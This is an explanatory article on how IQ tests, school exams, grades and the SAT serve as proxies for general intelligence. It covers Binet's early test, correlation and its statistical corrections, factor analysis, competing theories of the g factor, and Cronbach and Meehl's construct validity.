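# Measuring intelligence: how far school tests and grades stand in for general ability

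## What are intelligence tests, school exams and grades, and how is one checked against another?

Intelligence, as psychologists use the word, is a general capacity to reason, solve problems, grasp complex ideas and learn from experience. Nobody can observe it directly, but people can observe performance, such as test answers, exam marks and school grades. Each of these is a proxy, a measure that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use such proxies to place children, colleges use them to admit students, and some employers consider them when hiring. People have long disagreed about how far to trust them. One popular view is that school results have almost nothing to do with later life, while another is that a test score measures the mind directly. Developers of AI models have recently joined the debate, since they also use exams to rank their systems.

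Much of the disagreement is about the difference between ability and knowledge. Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, describes intelligence as the potential to learn any information, and knowledge and skill as what a person has already learned. The distinction is clear in theory, but Strenze acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether intelligence tests measure general ability or particular things people have learned.

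The measures that recur in this debate are intelligence tests, school exams, admission tests and teachers' grades. They differ mainly in how much taught material they cover and in who does the marking.

### The intelligence test

The earliest mental tests failed when psychologists checked them against school grades. Late in the nineteenth century, Francis Galton in England measured eyesight, hearing and breathing capacity, on the theory that people with sharper senses are more intelligent. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell continued this work. According to Minton's *Introduction to New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level* (1998), Cattell's group then looked for a relationship between sensory discrimination and academic grades and found none. By 1901 psychologists had mostly abandoned the approach.

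In 1904 the French minister of public instruction appointed the psychologist Alfred Binet to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up with their lessons. The commission wanted special classes for these children and needed a way to identify them. Binet and a young physician, Théodore Simon, tried out many short tasks on children from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums. According to Minton, they kept the thirty tasks that best separated children thought to be slow from the rest. The tasks in the first working intelligence test were therefore chosen partly using other people's judgments of who was slow, so some agreement between such tests and school performance was built in from the start.

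Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, set out the tasks in rough order of difficulty. In the easiest, the child only has to follow a lighted match with their eyes. In harder ones, the child repeats three digits, or arranges five identical-looking boxes weighing 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 grams from heaviest to lightest. Among the hardest, the child works out what time it would be if the two hands of a clock at twenty past six changed places (half past four), and explains the difference between esteem and affection. An examination took at most twenty minutes. Binet also gave rules for marking. For the weights, the examiner adds up how many places each box is from its correct position, so the order 12, 9, 6, 3, 15 gets an error of eight, made up of four for the heaviest box and one for each of the others.

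Binet meant to keep schooling out of his intelligence test, so the examiner was to treat the child "as a complete ignoramus knowing neither how to read nor write". He only partly succeeded. One task asks how a fly differs from a butterfly, and Binet admitted that some normal eight- and nine-year-olds in Paris had never seen a butterfly, so the examiner had to check first. A child who has not learned to tell the time cannot solve the clock puzzle.

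Binet also said that the scale put children in order, which was enough for practical purposes, but did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length. The 1908 revision tied that order to age. It placed a task at the six-year level if at least 75% of six-year-olds passed it, and a six-year-old who performed like an average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight. Later psychologists divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100. The division explains the name "intelligence quotient", or IQ, and gives that child a score of 133.

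Modern tests have kept the name and dropped the division. The test maker gives the tasks to a large sample of people of each age and notes the average total and the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The maker then rescales the totals so that the average becomes 100 and the standard deviation 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − average raw score) / standard deviation of raw scores

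If an age group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, someone who scores 62 is 1.2 standard deviations above the average and gets an IQ of 118. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 84% of people fall below 115 and about 98% below 130. An IQ therefore shows where a person stands relative to others, much as Binet's scale did. It has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70.

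Adding up scores on tasks as different as digit repetition and clock puzzles makes sense only if the tasks have something in common. Psychologists call this common part general ability, or g, and estimate it from how scores on the tasks rise and fall together. Today they give intelligence tests mostly in schools and clinics, often to one person at a time, to help decide whether someone needs special teaching or has an impairment.

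### School exams and grades

Binet used the term "pedagogical method" for judging children by the sum of what they had learned. The school exam is a standardised form of this method. All pupils sit the same paper on taught material, and examiners mark all the answers by the same rules. Pupils in England, for example, take GCSEs in individual subjects at about sixteen. A mark scheme sets out in advance what earns credit. For the question "Solve 3x + 7 = 22", a scheme might allow one mark for reaching 3x = 15 and one for x = 5, so a pupil who gets only the last step wrong still earns half the marks. Essays are harder to mark this way, so the scheme describes what a weak, middling or strong answer looks like, and examiners practise on sample scripts until their marks roughly agree. Schools and governments use the results to certify what pupils know, and universities and employers read the certificates.

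Teachers give grades, which cover a whole course. A teacher might count a final exam for 40%, class tests for 30% and homework for 30%. A pupil who scores 80, 70 and 90 on the three gets 80 overall, which is a B in many American schools. Those schools turn letters into numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on) and average them into a grade point average, or GPA. Two As and two Bs in courses of equal weight make a GPA of 3.5. Because a grade sums up months of work, it reflects attendance, effort and punctual homework as well as understanding. It also depends on the teacher, because classrooms do not share a mark scheme, so a B from a strict school may represent higher achievement than an A from a lenient one.

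### The admission test

Colleges that draw applicants from thousands of schools face that problem, and they use admission tests to get around it. The best known is the American SAT, which grew out of intelligence testing for soldiers. During the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the US Army to test its recruits with the Army Alpha, which was the first mass-administered IQ test, according to Frontline's *A Brief History of the SAT*. Carl Brigham of Princeton, one of Yerkes's assistants, later adapted the test for college applicants, mainly by making it harder.

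On 23 June 1926 the College Board, an association of colleges, gave Brigham's test to 8,040 students, a figure from The Week's *The SAT at 100* (2026). They had 97 minutes for 315 questions, or about 18 seconds each. Smithsonian magazine's *100 Years Ago, Students Across the U.S. Took the First SAT* (2026) reprints several of the questions. In one, students had to give the next two numbers in the series 5, 15, 17, 51, 53. The rule is to alternate between multiplying by three and adding two, so the answers are 159 and 161. In another, they had to find the word that relates to air as electricity relates to copper; the answer is sound. Neither question belongs to a particular school subject, and either could appear in an intelligence test.

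Brigham later gave up the idea that such questions reveal native intelligence. In a 1923 book he had read the army scores as proof that some races and nationalities were more intelligent than others. Horace Mann Bond, a leading figure in African American education, replied with a small study in which scores correlated with school resources, and in 1930 Brigham published a retraction. He now believed the scores were "a composite including schooling, family background, familiarity with English" and much else (quoted in Ravitch, 2020). Saretzky (1982), in *Carl Campbell Brigham, The Native Intelligence Hypothesis*, doubts that the SAT itself was meant to keep people out, and points out that elite colleges were already using quotas by 1926.

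The SAT has since replaced games, puzzles and vocabulary words with material that pupils learn in high school, Andrew Ho, a Harvard specialist in educational measurement, told Harvard Gazette's *A century of the SAT* (2026). The College Board dropped "aptitude" from the name in 1994 and later removed the analogies. Today's SAT has 44 mathematics questions and 54 on reading and writing, and is scored from 400 to 1600. Scores from 1926 and 2026 are rather different proxies because the original test was close to an IQ test, while the current one is close to a school exam.

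About two million students a year still take the SAT, but far fewer colleges require it than once did. Smithsonian magazine reports that under 10% of American institutions that grant bachelor's degrees require a score from the SAT or its rival, the ACT, for entry in autumn 2026, and that about 2,000 of roughly 2,300 let applicants decide whether to submit one. Admissions officers who look at scores usually weigh them together with GPA, essays and recommendations.

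### Correlation, and what it means for one person

Showing that a score measures what it is supposed to measure takes several kinds of evidence, which psychologists group together as construct validity. The most basic kind, which Cattell's tests failed to provide, is evidence that people who do well on one measure also tend to do well on another. The correlation, r, measures the strength of that tendency.

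To calculate the correlation, r, between an intelligence test and a school exam, researchers express each of a pupil's two results as a distance from that measure's average, in standard deviations, with a minus sign for results below it. They then multiply each pupil's two distances and average the products over all pupils. Pupils who are high on both measures or low on both raise r, while those who are high on one and low on the other lower it. The value of r ranges from −1 to 1. At 0 the two measures have no linear relationship, and at 1 one score determines the other exactly. When the second measure is an outcome that people want to forecast, such as college grades, researchers call it the criterion and call r the test's predictive validity.

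A correlation of .5 sounds like half of something, and it is hard to say half of what. A chance is easier to picture. For normally distributed scores, the probability that someone above average on one measure is also above average on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived from a plot. One coordinate is a person's score on the first measure, and the other is the part of their second score that the first does not predict. With both in standard units, a large population forms a round cloud. The people above average on both measures fill a wedge with its point at the centre and an angle of 90° plus arcsin(r). Everyone above average on the first measure fills half the cloud, so dividing the wedge's angle by 180° gives the chance that one of them is also above average on the second. With no correlation, the wedge is a quarter of the cloud and the chance is 50%.

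| r | Chance of being above average on the second measure, given above average on the first | Expected score on the second measure for someone at 130 on the first (both on the IQ scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| .10 | 53% | 103 |
| .21 | 57% | 106 |
| .30 | 60% | 109 |
| .50 | 67% | 115 |
| .70 | 75% | 121 |
| .81 | 80% | 124 |
| .90 | 86% | 127 |

The same percentages apply to pairs of people. East Carolina University's *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* gives an example from Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was .40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

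These figures leave much uncertainty about any individual. At r = .5, the spread of second scores among people with the same first score is still about 87% of the spread in the whole population. In an example from Mõttus's *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, someone who guesses at random whether a worker's job performance is in the lowest, middle or highest third is right 33.3% of the time. Knowing which third the worker is in for conscientiousness raises that by 7.2 percentage points.

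A weak correlation can still help an institution that makes thousands of decisions. If a college admits the top half of its applicants on a measure that correlates .21 with later grades, it can expect those grades to average about a sixth of a standard deviation higher than if it had chosen at random. That gain is modest, and predicting how any one applicant will do remains close to a coin toss.

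A correlation between test scores and grades does not show what causes it. Able children may earn better marks, but good schooling may also raise test scores, and parents with money and time may help with both.

### Measurement error

A child who takes two versions of the same test a week apart will usually get different scores, because of a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess or an examiner's slip. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from such accidents. Test makers estimate it by correlating two versions of a test, two halves of one version, or the marks that two examiners give to the same essays. Even when reliability is high, a single score is uncertain. On an IQ test with a reliability of .90, the error has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − .90), or nearly 5 points, so a child who scores 112 today could easily score 107 next month.

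Random error makes any two measures look less closely related than the things behind them. It adds to the spread of each set of scores and adds nothing to their tendency to move together. The correction reverses this:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Suppose an intelligence test with a reliability of .90 correlates .50 with exam marks whose reliability is .80. Correcting for measurement error means dividing .50 by the square root of .90 × .80, which is .85, and gives a correlation of .59. For two pupils picked at random, the chance that the one who is higher on the test is also higher on the exam rises from 67% to 70%. If both reliabilities were .60, the same observed correlation would rise to .83, so it is important to know where the reliabilities came from.

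The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a pupil has a fever during both tests, the illness lowers both scores and raises the observed correlation, which the correction then inflates further. The reliabilities must also be accurate for the group being tested. If they are too low, the formula can produce impossible correlations above 1. For example, an observed correlation of .70 with reliabilities of .60 and .70 is "corrected" to 1.08.

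Researchers must also choose whether to correct one measure or both for measurement error. Correcting both estimates how closely the two attributes would correlate if they were measured perfectly, which is what a theory of intelligence needs. An admissions office has to work with the scores it gets, errors included, so for practical selection Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, correct for error in the criterion (the outcome being predicted) but not in the predictor.

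### Selected groups

A college can compare admission scores with later grades only for the students it admitted. Those students tend to have high, similar scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between scores and grades, a problem called range restriction. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, show how large the effect can be with 5,000 simulated cases in which a test correlates .60 with performance. Among the half with the higher test scores, the correlation is .398, although the underlying relationship between test and performance is the same.

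In an experiment during the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps let 1,036 soldiers begin pilot training regardless of their scores on the aptitude tests. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, describe the psychologist R. L. Thorndike's results. Every test predicted success in training across the whole group. Among only those who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war, some of the correlations between test scores and success were no longer statistically significant, and one had turned negative. If the Air Corps had admitted only qualified applicants, as it normally did, its researchers might have discarded tests that did predict success.

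The standard correction needs one extra number, u, the standard deviation of scores in the whole population divided by that in the selected group:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

*Correct correlations for restriction of range*, from R Documentation, lists this formula as Thorndike's Case 2. It assumes that each extra point on the test goes with the same average gain in the criterion for everyone, admitted or not, and that people scatter equally widely around that average at every score. Under these assumptions, selection changes only the spread of test scores, and the formula follows from restoring the lost spread. If r = .20 and u = 1.5, the numerator is .30 and the denominator is √(1 + .04 × 1.25), or 1.025. The corrected correlation is about .29, which raises the chance that someone above average on the test is also above average on the criterion from 56% to 59%. If r = .30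 and u = 2, the corrected correlation is .53.

That reasoning assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter. The formula also assumes that the college selected only on the test and that u refers to the right population. Carretta and Ree give the example of a law school that takes u from national test norms. The school wants to know how well the test works among its own applicants. They are probably more alike than test takers nationwide, so the national figure would make the correction too large.

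The assumption about how people were selected causes more trouble, because people rarely get into a college or a job on one score alone. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much this matters. Choosing the top half directly on a test cuts the standard deviation of its scores to .60 of what it was, so u is 1.67. Choosing people on something else that correlates .50 or less with the test leaves the standard deviation at .90 or more of its original value unless selection is extremely strict, so u is at most about 1.11. An observed correlation of .20 is corrected to .32 if u is 1.67, but only to .22 if u is 1.11. Researchers who apply a u from studies of direct selection everywhere will therefore overcorrect, and Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring researchers have done this for decades.

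The formula can also undercorrect. In another of Dunbar and Linn's simulations, selection on a composite score that overlaps heavily with the test lowers the correlation from .60 to .414. The simple formula, using the test's own standard deviations, raises it only to .540.

Restriction of range can even reverse the ranking of two measures. In an example from Dunbar and Linn, one measure correlates .50 with the criterion and another correlates .45. When only the top tenth on the first measure are selected, its correlation falls to .23 and the other's falls to .31. If a college admits students mainly on test scores and then finds that school grades predict better among them, its own admissions policy may be the reason.

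Both corrections often apply to the same result, and together they can change it substantially. Brown and colleagues start with an observed correlation of .30 among selected people, a criterion reliability of .60 and u = 2. Applying both corrections raises the correlation to .64. Expressed as chances, this is a rise from 60% to 72%, and it comes entirely from assumptions about unobserved people and unobserved error-free scores. The corrected figure is also less certain than the raw one, because the corrections increase its standard error, the margin for chance variation between samples.

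There is evidence that the corrections make correlations more accurate. Carretta and Ree cite a check by Held and Foley on 147,288 US Navy enlistment test scores, for which the true correlations were known. Held and Foley selected from the data more and more strictly, then applied the formulas. Every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one, though less so when selection was extreme. Carretta and Ree also quote Linn, Harnisch and Dunbar, who in 1981 drew on more than 700 validity studies to recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected correlations side by side.

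## Is there one general ability behind the scores?

Soon after most psychologists had given up on sensory tests, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* (1904) that scores on such tests correlated with school performance. He tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school that sent its pupils on to Harrow. The children had to tell which of two notes was higher, which of two cards was darker or which of two weights was heavier. He compared the results with exam rankings, with a ranking for musical talent and, in the village, with ratings of each child's cleverness in school and common sense outside it.

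At the preparatory school, every measure correlated positively with every other. The correlation was .83 between classics and French, .64 between English and mathematics, and .51 between mathematics and music. The lowest, between music and telling notes apart, was .40. The correlations did not have to be positive. Studying Latin leaves less time for algebra, so one might have expected boys who were good at one to be worse at the other.

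Later researchers found the same pattern almost everywhere they looked, and now call it the positive manifold. John Carroll published the largest check in 1993. According to Strenze, Carroll went through 460 data sets from earlier studies and found that scores on different ability tests consistently tended to correlate positively. Results in different school subjects also correlate positively.

Spearman went further and argued that one mental function lay behind all these measures. In the village, ratings of intelligence correlated only .38 on average with the sensory tests. He corrected for measurement error by dividing .38 by the square root of .55 × .25, where .55 was the average correlation among the ratings and .25 the average among the sensory tests. The result was about 1, so he concluded that what the senses had in common was identical to what the ratings had in common. To show that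 the formula worked, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The bands they hit correlated .52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, the correct value because they had aimed at the same bands.

The formula was sound, but the numbers he put into it for the village were unreliable. If the .25 had been .35, the corrected correlation would have been .87. In a group of 24 children, chance could easily make that much difference.

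### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's argument, explains the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables called factors. In the simplest version, each score has one part that comes from a factor common to all the tests and another that is specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with the common factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, only the common factor can make two tests correlate, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

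Suppose four tests have loadings of .8 (puzzles), .7 (vocabulary), .6 (arithmetic) and .5 (digit recall). Puzzles and vocabulary should then correlate .8 × .7, or .56. The full set is:

| | Puzzles (.8) | Vocabulary (.7) | Arithmetic (.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (.7) | .56 | | |
| Arithmetic (.6) | .48 | .42 | |
| Digit recall (.5) | .40 | .35 | .30 |

A researcher sees only the correlations and has to work out the loadings from them. Multiplying the two correlations that involve puzzles and dividing by the one that does not gives .56 × .48 / .42 = .64, which is the square of the loading for puzzles, .8. Real correlations never fit exactly, so software searches for the loadings whose products come closest. Squaring the four loadings and averaging them gives the share of the variation in scores that the factor describes, here about 44%. For real intelligence tests, *Individual Differences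 in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual figure at 40–60%. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, a critic of g, puts it at around a third.

The correlations also provide a test, due to Spearman, of whether one factor is enough. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives .56 × .30, .48 × .35 and .40 × .42. All three products are .168, because each equals all four loadings multiplied together. Suppose that arithmetic and digit recall both also depend on skill with numbers, which raises their correlation from .30 to .50. The first product becomes .28 while the other two stay at .168, so one factor can no longer explain all the correlations.

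Spearman's four school subjects, classics, French, English and mathematics, nearly pass the test, with products of .53, .52 and .47. But he had complete results from at most 33 boys, so each correlation could be off by .05 to .10 by chance, and the data could not have revealed a modest second factor. He did find one when he compared similar subjects. Even after correction, what two Latin exercises shared correlated only .86 with what two French exercises shared, so some of what each pair measured was specific to its language.

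Larger and more varied data sets showed that scores on similar tests correlate more strongly than a single factor can explain. Shalizi writes in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that nobody seriously defends the single-factor theory in its original form.

### The layered model

Psychologists kept the general factor and put other factors underneath it. They now commonly use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has narrow skills at the bottom, such as knowing words or continuing a number series, broad abilities above them, and general ability, or g, at the top.

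Two of the broad abilities matter most for comparing intelligence tests with school exams. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve new, abstract problems, and crystallised intelligence is knowledge acquired at home and at school. *FLUX (Fluid Intelligence Luxembourg)* (2025), which presents a reasoning test for multilingual children, summarises Cattell's view that children use fluid reasoning to build this knowledge. Fluid reasoning starts to decline in early or middle adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing.

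The same arithmetic of loadings applies here. Suppose a matrix puzzle loads .8 on fluid reasoning, which loads .9 on g, and a vocabulary test loads .8 on acquired knowledge, which loads .7 on g. The puzzle and the vocabulary test are connected only through g, so they correlate .8 × .9 × .7 × .8, or .40. Two such vocabulary tests correlate .8 × .8, or .64. The model therefore fits both of the facts that Spearman's single factor could not reconcile, that all the tests correlate and that similar tests correlate more.

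The general factor does not explain why test scores vary together. Conway and colleagues consider it an excellent description of the pattern, but object that psychologists often call it a theory of intelligence. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, make the same complaint. They argue that a blood pressure reading is valid because doctors know how pressure moves the mercury, and that nobody has a comparable account of how differences between minds produce differences in test scores.

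### One common cause

Spearman explained g as a kind of mental energy that powers all intellectual work. His best-known successor, Arthur Jensen, also treated g as a real property of people. Others have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells as its basis, but no candidate is generally accepted. If g is real in this sense, researchers should eventually find one measurable property that affects performance on every test, and among people with equal amounts of it, scores on tests of different broad abilities should not correlate.

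Defenders of a common cause often cite twin and adoption studies, which suggest that many of the same genes affect different mental abilities. Trzaskowski and colleagues (2013) discuss this result under the name "generalist genes". We would expect it if genes acted on a single general ability. But Shalizi shows that evidence of inheritance cannot settle the question, because any sum of heritable traits is itself heritable. For example, height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is too, even though it corresponds to nothing in the body.

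### Overlapping samples of many processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general ability. He supposed that the mind contains very many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on some of them. Two tests would then correlate because they happen to use some of the same bonds.

Suppose there is a pool of 1,000 equally important processes, and the puzzle test uses 640 of them at random and the vocabulary test 490. By chance, the two tests will share about 314. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 640 × 490, which is .56, as in the single-factor example. If the other two tests use 360 and 250 processes, all six correlations match that example, and so do the three products. Spearman's test therefore cannot distinguish one cause from a thousand, because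 in Thomson's model a test's loading is the square root of the share of the pool that it uses.

In a larger version, Shalizi simulated 1,000 people, each with 2,766 independent abilities. They took 11 tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence test. Only three of the abilities affected scores on every test. Yet a single factor described 48% of the variation in scores, and by a standard statistical check no second factor was needed. Over a thousand repetitions, a single factor described 29% of the variation on average.

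*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised to Thomson's model. First, the model predicts that tests calling on more of the mind will have higher loadings on g, but some very narrow tests load highly. Second, repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, though they look almost alike, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, where the model leads one to expect a general decline. Shalizi adds that the model's scores easily pass statistical tests for a single factor that real intelligence tests fail. These are good reasons to reject random sampling from one undivided pool, but they do not justify inferring a general cause from a general factor.

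### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a theory called mutualism, in which mental abilities may support one another as they develop. Better memory helps a child learn strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The researchers compare this to a lake. If biologists found that lakes with clean water also had more fish and more kinds of plants, they would explain it by the way the parts of an ecosystem support one another, without looking for a "general lake factor".

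In their model each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Growth stops when

level of ability = its own limit + contributions from the other abilities

Suppose memory and reasoning each have a limit of 10, and each adds a fifth of its level to the other. Both end up at 12.5. If a child's memory limit is 14 instead, memory reaches 16.7 and reasoning rises to 13.3, even though the limit on reasoning is still 10. Across many children, memory and reasoning will therefore correlate.

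The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were uncorrelated. The abilities did not correlate without mutual help, but when every pair helped each other a little, the correlations were close to .5 and one factor fitted the scores. The researchers got practically the same result when they removed the help and gave the abilities correlated limits, as in a common-cause theory. When related abilities helped each other more than unrelated ones, four group factors appeared below a general one.

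Mutualism also changes what a high total score means. One person may score well because an exceptional memory has improved their other abilities, another because exceptional language skills have done so, and a third because none of their abilities is weak enough to hold back the others.

The theory predicts that a gain in one ability should later produce gains in others, which the common-cause and sampling theories do not predict. It also suggests that abilities should be more separate at the start of life. Some genetic research fits this. According to *Verbal and non-verbal skills in early childhood* (2024), different genes seem to affect different abilities in young children, and their effects become general as children grow up.

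Other results fit the model less well. Gignac (2013), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, compared the strength of the general factor in 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. The factor's strength rose a little up to about age ten, but much or all of the rise came from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, followed 17,979 American children and found that loadings on the general factor stayed about the same, while most loadings on specific subjects and skills increased. Neither result rules out the model, because in some versions the general factor reaches full strength very early, before most of these children took a test. A common cause that grows with age would also produce a rise, so a rise would not be specific to this model.

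Studies that follow the same children over time should be more informative, because they can test whether one ability helps another grow. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that fluid reasoning and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, strengthened each other. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) simulated data with the same correlations and analysed them in five ways. The usual method showed an effect of learning on later reasoning, but no clear effect in the other direction. A second standard method showed neither effect. When they analysed the data in reverse time order, which should reverse the sign of a real effect, the sign stayed the same. A model in which neither ability influenced the other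 also fitted well. They had earlier raised similar doubts about a 2017 study of vocabulary and reasoning. Mutualism could still be true, but these studies do not show it.

### Shared executive processes

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's, but it names the processes and holds that tests do not draw on them at random. Nearly all mental tests require some executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, filter out distractions and suppress a tempting wrong answer. Verbal tests also use verbal processes, and spatial tests use spatial ones. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that this produces the layered pattern because the executive processes make all tests correlate, while the specialised ones make similar tests correlate more strongly with each other. Because no single process is used in every question, the theory does not include a general ability.

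Kovacs and Conway also assume that a strength in one area cannot make up for a weakness in another, which makes executive processes a bottleneck. To solve a spatial puzzle, for example, a person has to meet its executive demands and its spatial demands separately. If the chance of meeting the executive demands is 50% and the chance of meeting the spatial demands is 90%, the chance of solving the puzzle is .50 × .90, or 45%. Raising the spatial chance to 99% increases the total only to about 50%, while raising the executive chance to 90% increases it to 81%.

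This leads to two predictions. People with weak executive processes should do badly on tests of every kind, so correlations between tests should be stronger among low scorers than among high scorers. Some studies have found this pattern, but van der Maas and colleagues report that it does not replicate consistently. The second prediction is that keeping executive processes busy should hurt reasoning more than filling memory does. The experiment in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) supports this. People did worse on a hard matrix-reasoning test when a second task occupied their executive attention, but not when it occupied their verbal or visual storage.

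Whether there are several executive processes is less certain. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* (2024) found that different executive tasks share one factor, and that this factor measured only how fast people take in information. If that holds up, process overlap theory starts to resemble the old idea that g is mental speed. Conway and colleagues concede that they have not yet specified the executive processes. When they reanalysed three data sets, the results did not match their simulation, and they attribute the mismatch largely to the methods of the original studies.

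The explanations are also compatible with one another. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) consider models that combine a common cause, sampling and mutual help. Comparing how well models fit test scores is unlikely to show how much each explanation contributes. In *How to compare psychometric factor and network models*, Kan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed scores from a standard adult intelligence test and favoured a network of linked abilities over a common factor. But van Bork and colleagues warn that research on general factors mostly compares models that are almost indistinguishable statistically but radically different in meaning, so small chance differences between samples can decide which model fits better.

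### What a general factor proves

Critics of g go further and say that the general factor was never evidence of anything. Shalizi points to a theorem about tables of positive numbers, which implies that if all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, every test must have a positive loading on the leading factor. He generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and on average one factor described 47% of the variation. He gets a similar factor from data on cars, where price, weight, length and horsepower mostly rise together, and it amounts to the size of the car.

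The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had made the related objection in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) that different sets of factors can account for the same correlations. Suppose a verbal and a numerical test both load .8 on a general factor, and load .3 and −.3 on a second factor that contrasts words with numbers. Their correlation is .64 − .09, or .55. A verbal factor and a numerical factor can describe the same tests without a general one. Each test then loads .78 on its own factor and .35 on the other, and the correlation is again .55. Defenders of g reply that verbal and numerical factors are more realistic if they are allowed to correlate, and that a general factor then reappears above them. Shalizi's theorem applies to that factor as well.

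The theorem assumes the positive correlations but does not explain them. Shalizi suspects that test makers are partly responsible, because they accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones. The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, replies that if so, a battery designed to measure several independent abilities should contain many zero or negative correlations. Carroll's 460 data sets count against Shalizi's suspicion, and so do Spearman's data, since nobody designed Latin, mathematics and music to correlate. The positive correlations therefore reflect something about people, but they need not come from a cause inside the head, because good nutrition, good schools and a calm home could improve several separate abilities at once.

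A factor also describes differences between people, which may not match what happens within any one of them. Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, followed Greek-speaking children in four studies. In one, the pattern of correlations between abilities hardly changed over three yearly tests, but the children who improved broadly in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another, which tested children repeatedly between ages five and seven, abilities were much less correlated within a child over time than between children. Measures of change contain a lot of error, which weakens such links. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that g makes all of a child's abilities improve together.

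Test scores can predict performance whether or not there is one general ability behind them. If a job depends only on 400 of the 1,000 independent processes in Thomson's pool, the puzzle test, which uses 640, will share about 256 with the job, and its scores will correlate .51 with performance. Shalizi accepts that IQ can predict grades and salaries, though he thinks people exaggerate how well, and he calls general tests better than nothing where no specialised test exists. In *What Is IQ?*, Kovacs and Conway (2019) also keep the IQ score, but they interpret it as an index of several abilities, much as a price index summarises the prices of many goods without causing any of them.

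As an index, g can still summarise a varied set of tests, rank people roughly and forecast outcomes that draw on many abilities. It cannot explain why someone scored well, since "high g" would only restate that the person did well on many tests. Nobody can calculate a person's exact g from their scores either. Even if Spearman had been right and measurement were perfect, four tests would give four equations with five unknowns, one for g and four for the abilities specific to each test. The index also depends on which tests go into it, so a battery heavy in vocabulary will rank people somewhat differently from one heavy in puzzles. Two people with an IQ of 110 may also need quite different help at school.

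## What must be shown before a score counts as a measure of intelligence?

A test can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what it measures. If people who arrange coloured blocks quickly also turn out to be good workers, an employer can use a block test to decide whom to hire. Calling the same test a measure of intelligence is a bigger claim, and psychologists still disagree about what would justify it.

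Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained why the two usual checks on a test fall short for intelligence. One is to correlate scores with a criterion, but there is no criterion that everyone would accept as a measure of intelligence. Grades partly reflect effort, and teachers misjudge children. The other is to show that the questions fairly sample a body of material, as with a school exam, but intelligence has no set body of material to sample. Cronbach and Meehl therefore proposed treating "this test measures intelligence" as a scientific hypothesis about a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly.

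### A network of predictions

A construct such as intelligence gets its meaning from a theory about how it relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called these relations a nomological network, meaning a network of laws. The theory might predict that scores rise through childhood, that high scorers learn unfamiliar material faster, and that scores barely correlate with running speed. A successful prediction supports both the test and the theory.

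"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary anxiety test. Scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Anxiety could explain this result, but so could academic ambition, because ambitious students would sweat too. The researcher therefore looks for results that only one of the two explanations would predict. The test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation. Predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than many similar ones, because it is harder to think of a rival explanation that fits them all.

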